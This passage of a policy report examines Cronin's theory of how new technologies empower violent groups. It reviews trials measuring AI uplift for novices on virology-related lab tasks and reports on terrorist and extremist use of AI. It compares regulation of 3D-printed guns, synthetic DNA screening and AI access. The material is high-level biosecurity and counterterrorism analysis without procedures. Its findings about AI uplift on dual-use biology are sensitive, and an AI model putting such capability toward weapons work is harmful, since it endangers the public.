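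Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave difficult biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet. They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than with novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities.

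The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar benefit in planning. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the odds that non-experts would write a feasible plan for a virology experiment were 4.7 times as high with AI as with the internet alone.

The largest laboratory trial had much less impressive results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave half of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the rest only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without a teacher on tasks representing parts of the process of making a virus. Only 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group. In a separate survey, specialists and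 experienced forecasters had predicted 27 and 12 per cent.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The AI group did get further, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made no difference or even lowered the chance of success. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The organisers provided the laboratory and materials, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one project, so the participants had an easier job than someone working alone in secret.

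AI seemed to help more in a smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to get bacteria to make a harmless protein. Three of the five with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. With such small groups, that difference could easily be due to chance. In early tests, one version of ChatGPT repeatedly told people to press a red button that the equipment didn't have.

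Bad advice also mattered in the larger trial. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. On one task, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. The new analysis found that only 29 had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked, of whom 12 (41 per cent) succeeded. Many of the others may have failed because of the advice they received, before their practical skill could decide the outcome.

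That makes the trial weaker evidence for a lasting skill barrier. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes, and they suggest that future trials could find larger benefits. AISI says novices in its internal studies used AI to complete hard laboratory tasks, but it doesn't publish success rates or a comparison with people working without AI.

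These trials tested novices, the people Cronin already considered least dangerous. Hong and colleagues point out that trained scientists are better at recognising wrong answers and asking useful follow-up questions. AI might therefore help Cronin's insiders more than it helped these participants, although experts also have less to learn.

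## How does AI compare in her account, and what governance does she propose?

In *Power to the People*, Cronin presents AI mainly as a way for one person to control many machines, rather than as a source of expert advice. She wants to reduce the dangers of open technology by making companies accountable for the risks of what they sell and having governments regulate them without stifling invention. Few of her proposals are specific to 3D printing, and those on biotechnology mostly concern education and research.

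### One person directing many machines

Cronin's book devotes a chapter, "An Army of One Launches Many", to AI and autonomy. The chapter is about systems integration, the last of the three military functions that she thinks private groups can now perform. The topics listed on the contents page include self-driving truck bombs, hijacked internet-connected devices, swarms and small killer robots.

Cronin places machines on a spectrum according to how much they do without a person. Stiles (2023), in *Book Review − Power to the People*, describes four levels:

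- Automatic: the machine responds directly to a signal from its surroundings, but a person has to deploy it or switch it on.
- Semi-autonomous: the machine interprets its surroundings and suggests an action, which a person must approve.
- Supervised autonomous: the machine relies more on its own processing, but a person can intervene.
- Fully autonomous: the machine needs no person. Stiles equates this level with artificial intelligence and reports Cronin's view that it did not yet exist but was on the way.

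Jennifer Spindel, a political scientist writing in the roundtable by Law and colleagues, says Cronin thought non-state groups were unlikely to obtain or adopt full AI and expected them to use autonomous and semi-autonomous systems instead. Hammes reports that Cronin believed every component of a "slaughterbot", a small drone that finds and kills people by itself, was already on sale. But someone still has to make the components work together. Being able to buy them does not show that a small group could build a reliable weapon, just as owning a cheap printer does not show that someone can make a good gun.

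Putting AI at the far end of the spectrum also confuses independence with intelligence, since a crude machine can act without supervision and a very capable AI system may only give advice. AI could therefore be useful to terrorists before fully autonomous weapons were available.

### Closed to build, open to use

In her 2020 article on strategic surprise, Cronin contrasted AI with the Manhattan Project, the secret government programme that built the first atomic bombs. Private companies were leading AI research, and she put them ten years ahead of the Pentagon. She counted "simple forms of artificial intelligence accessible to all" among the products of open innovation. She warned that companies without clear ethical limits could accidentally start an arms race "where humanity loses".

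She returned to the subject in a 2023 opinion piece for Fox News, after the release of ChatGPT. She argued that the United States had strong rules for military AI but had done nothing to regulate the release of generative AI to the public, while China had done the opposite. She criticised Chinese censorship but thought people in democracies would benefit from some of China's other measures, including security assessments before a model's release and legal liability for the harm it causes.

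The dangers she lists in that article include disinformation, malicious software, mass unemployment and "novel biological toxins". She says that language models can "produce" such toxins, which overstates what they can do. A model can suggest a toxin, but someone has to make it, as Cronin pointed out a year earlier when discussing the drug-discovery exercise.

She also observes that the high cost of computing power leaves the most advanced models in the hands of a few companies. Almost anyone can use these models, however, so AI fits awkwardly into her division between open and closed technology. Nobel did not know what nineteenth-century bombers did with the dynamite they took home, but someone who uses a chatbot through a company's website relies on the company for every response. The company can refuse requests or close the account, though it loses that control if it lets people download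 the model.

Cronin has also described benefits of AI. In *The Good Fight*, an undated Marshall Scholars interview, she said machine learning can help counterterrorism agencies sort through huge amounts of data. In a 2025 comment quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's profile *Audrey Kurth Cronin*, she said the expansion of energy supplies for AI is a chance to replace vulnerable infrastructure.

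### How do the three technologies compare?

The table combines her views from different years. She does not assign biotechnology to any of her three functions, so the biotechnology entry is this report's application of her theory.

| | 3D printing | Biotechnology | AI and autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Reach, especially when combined with drones | Closest to reach | Systems integration |
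| Likely users | Terrorists, and extremists who share gun files | Insiders, careless experimenters and state proxies | Individuals and groups using commercial systems |
| Timing | Already in use, with gradual effects | No date, and little near-term danger of mass-casualty attacks by terrorists using known agents | Parts for small autonomous weapons already on sale by 2020, full autonomy still to come |
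| Worst case she describes | None specific to printing | A pathogen that kills millions and threatens humanity | An arms race that humanity loses |

AI also affects 3D printing and biotechnology. Cronin expects the greatest biological dangers to come from combining biology with fields such as AI, and a printed drone becomes more useful if it can steer itself.

### What terrorists do with AI

Other analysts now apply Cronin's theory of lethal empowerment to AI. In a Hudson Institute study of the Islamic State, Broekaert and Clarke write that the theory can help explain why terrorists chose particular technologies for their plots. One of their examples is the 2025 New Orleans attack, in which the attacker used smart glasses for reconnaissance. The glasses fit the theory because they are easy to buy and conceal, but the attacker killed people with a vehicle.

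Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, interviewed former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram in 2025 and 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), she found that AI had become a general-purpose tool in the group's routine operations. One former fighter told her that AI gave them accuracy when trial and error could be fatal.

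That is a good example of a commercial product becoming useful to a violent group without special adaptation. But former members may exaggerate, and we can't tell from their accounts how many attacks would have failed without AI. The think tank CSIS expects less dramatic effects. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, it argues that AI will probably reinforce existing trends, such as attacks by individuals and online propaganda, rather than create entirely new forms of terrorism. It also expects AI to strengthen counterterrorism, often at a substantial risk to privacy.

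Systems integration may matter first in recruitment. RSIS's *When AI Agents Recruit The Future of Extremist Radicalisation Online* warns about AI agents that can plan, remember earlier exchanges, use digital tools and coordinate other agents. One extremist could use them to run an operation that previously needed a team. This resembles Cronin's army of one, though the machines send messages rather than drop bombs. The warning is about what may come next, not a finding about present use.

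An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies give too little attention to ordinary attacks. They have hired specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and funded organisations that work on them, but have done relatively little about conventional weapons. Cronin's theory supports this complaint because it predicts that violent groups will usually prefer cheap, familiar tools. A company may still have good reason to spend more on a rare danger that could kill millions.

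### What the book proposes

Cronin sees profit as the main force that spreads new technologies, so she wants to use it to encourage protections. Hammes explains that she would threaten companies' profits by holding them accountable for informing the public of risks. Stiles adds that inventors and companies should also understand the risks and communicate them to policymakers. A company has a reason to make a safer product if concealing a danger costs more than fixing it.

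Her other main proposals in the book are regulation, stronger national security and public education in online literacy to make it harder for violent groups to manipulate people. She insists that regulation need not be stifling. In her reply to Avant and the other reviewers, she calls for a "middle way" between authoritarian repression and what she regards as America's failure to protect its people.

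Her 2020 article proposes more specific "smart regulations" that would improve the security of internet-connected devices, strengthen privacy standards, give people legal rights over their personal data, and protect against large-scale theft from databases. In the book, she illustrates the need for device security with a 2015 case in which two specialists remotely disabled the accelerator of a journalist's car, with his consent. Data rights would also be relevant to her concern about companies that collect genetic information.

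None of these proposals is specific to 3D printing, and the incentives would work less well there. A company that sells DNA or access to an AI model has customers, revenue and a reputation to lose. Many gun designers give their files away, so a threat to profits means little to them. Printer manufacturers do have profits to lose, but they sell general-purpose machines and may never learn what customers make with them.

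Avant warns that badly designed rules could prevent a great deal of good, because useful consumer products share most of the twelve traits. Since policymakers lack technical knowledge, as Cronin admits, Avant thinks Cronin should consider how regulation would work, not just say that it can avoid being stifling. Avant also recommends bodies such as the Global Network Initiative, in which companies, campaigners and academics cooperate to limit repression and violence online.

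Cronin replies that internet governance would be a different book, since some of the technologies she studies do not use the internet. That is a fair answer about the book's scope, but Avant's question about how to regulate also applies to drones and 3D printers.

### What she proposes for biology

The recommendations in Cronin's 2022 article on biotechnology are mainly for the US government. She leaves the management of biological risks at the global level to other authors. Her own proposals are about people's knowledge and habits:

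- Natural scientists should work with behavioural scientists, because specialists in biology often know little about motives for violence, and specialists in violence know little about biology.
- Senior officials and military leaders need retraining, especially on the connections between biotechnology and AI.
- Young scientists should take short courses on explaining research to policymakers and the public.
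- Terrorism scholars should learn about new technologies and rely less on old cases and databases.
- Ethics training for young scientists should have as high a priority as technical training.

Cronin calls it "simply unsupportable" to insist that professional norms and self-policing are working well. Her main evidence is the case of He Jiankui, whose peers' disapproval did not stop him from editing the twins' genes. She thinks it unwise to rely on the ethical codes of millions of scientists around the world.

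Cronin's strong faith in ethics training can be reconciled with this position if the training is for people who might cause harm through carelessness, such as the partly trained students who worry her. He Jiankui knew that other scientists opposed what he was doing, so another course would probably not have stopped him. It would not stop a malicious insider either. Cronin asks senior scientists to be more open about possible misuse, but she does not propose a new inspector, licence or penalty for those who ignore the rules.

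Cronin supports technical countermeasures, arguing that better biotechnology can help protect against biotechnology even when scientists' restraint fails. In 2017 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began Safe Genes, a $65 million programme in which researchers at five universities looked for ways to switch off CRISPR and other gene-editing tools. By 2022 scientists had reportedly discovered more than 50 proteins that interfere with CRISPR.

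Such a switch would be most useful against an editing tool that is still active. It would do nothing against a finished pathogen that no longer contains the tool, or one made by another method. Safe Genes therefore addresses only part of the danger Cronin describes.

### Did regulation stop the dynamite bombers?

Cronin's best precedent for regulation is dynamite. Hammes writes that regulation reduced bombings in Europe in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The United States did not regulate dynamite effectively, and bombings continued there until it dealt with their social causes. Anarchists and unionists carried out 216 bombings there between 1867 and 1934.

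The comparison supports regulation but does not isolate its effect, because European governments were also cooperating internationally on policing and intelligence. Stiles reports that Cronin considers this cooperation essential to ending the bombings, particularly in Europe. The American case also suggests that a country can reduce political violence without first controlling the weapon, though this may take a long time.

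Dynamite was also easier to regulate than a digital file. It came from factories, and each bomb used some up, so a bomber had to keep finding more, whereas people can copy a gun file without using it up. The closer modern equivalents are products that people have to keep buying from a supplier, such as ammunition or made-to-order DNA. Access to a company's AI model is similar, because the company can withdraw it.

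Hammes also warns against treating symptoms. He thinks two decades of strengthening America's domestic defences against terrorism helped to produce over-militarised police, who then confronted civil protesters. Cronin shares some of this concern, writing that the answer to the dangers of autonomous systems and AI is "not necessarily more traditional security".

### Are her recommendations too vague?

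Two reviewers find the practical part of the book disappointing. Ormsbee, in Strategic Studies Quarterly, says the book loses focus in its last three chapters and would be better with less "fluff" and more "actionable recommendations". Howes, writing for APS, calls the conclusion the weakest part, although she values its list of traits.

Their complaint seems largely justified. "Hold companies accountable" could mean a warning label, a fine or unlimited liability, which would affect a small printer company very differently. Cronin's 2020 list is clearer about which problems to tackle, and an official could act on her 2022 proposal for training courses. But neither article says which agency should be in charge, how much the measures would cost or how to tell whether they worked.

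### How do they compare with actual rules?

Governments have adopted measures on printed guns and orders for synthetic DNA that are much more specific than Cronin's proposals. These measures show some of the choices her general principles leave open.

In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a 2022 federal rule that treats some gun-making kits and unfinished gun parts as firearms. Businesses that sell them must have a licence, add serial numbers and check buyers' backgrounds. The rule comes close to Cronin's idea of making companies responsible. It does much less about someone who prints the main part at home from a free file, because federal law generally allows people to make guns for their own use without a serial number.

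Some states go further. California forbids anyone without a state manufacturing licence to print a gun. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute gun-printing files to anyone in the state who isn't a licensed or registered manufacturer. In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed requiring printer manufacturers to include technology that blocks gun printing. Her proposal would put the responsibility on companies with profits to lose, but software may not reliably distinguish gun parts from harmless pieces of plastic, and older printers could still print guns.

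In 2023 Canada changed its criminal code to make it an offence to possess these files for the purpose of illegally making or trafficking guns. Police can therefore act before anyone prints a weapon, although prosecutors have to prove what the suspect meant to do with the file. The law fits Cronin's "middle way" fairly well, since it punishes possessing files for a dangerous purpose without banning printers.

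For biotechnology, the most direct measure is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The supplier compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for it. American suppliers screened orders voluntarily when Cronin wrote her 2022 article, but she does not mention screening in her recommendations. In 2024 the US government issued a framework that required researchers with federal funding to buy from suppliers that screen, but it did not apply to buyers with only private funding. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

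Screening DNA orders uses a commercial bottleneck like the one that once made dynamite easier to control, and it could stop an outsider who has no good explanation for an order. It would be less effective against the people Cronin fears most, because a trained insider at a respected laboratory may have a good reason to order the same DNA.
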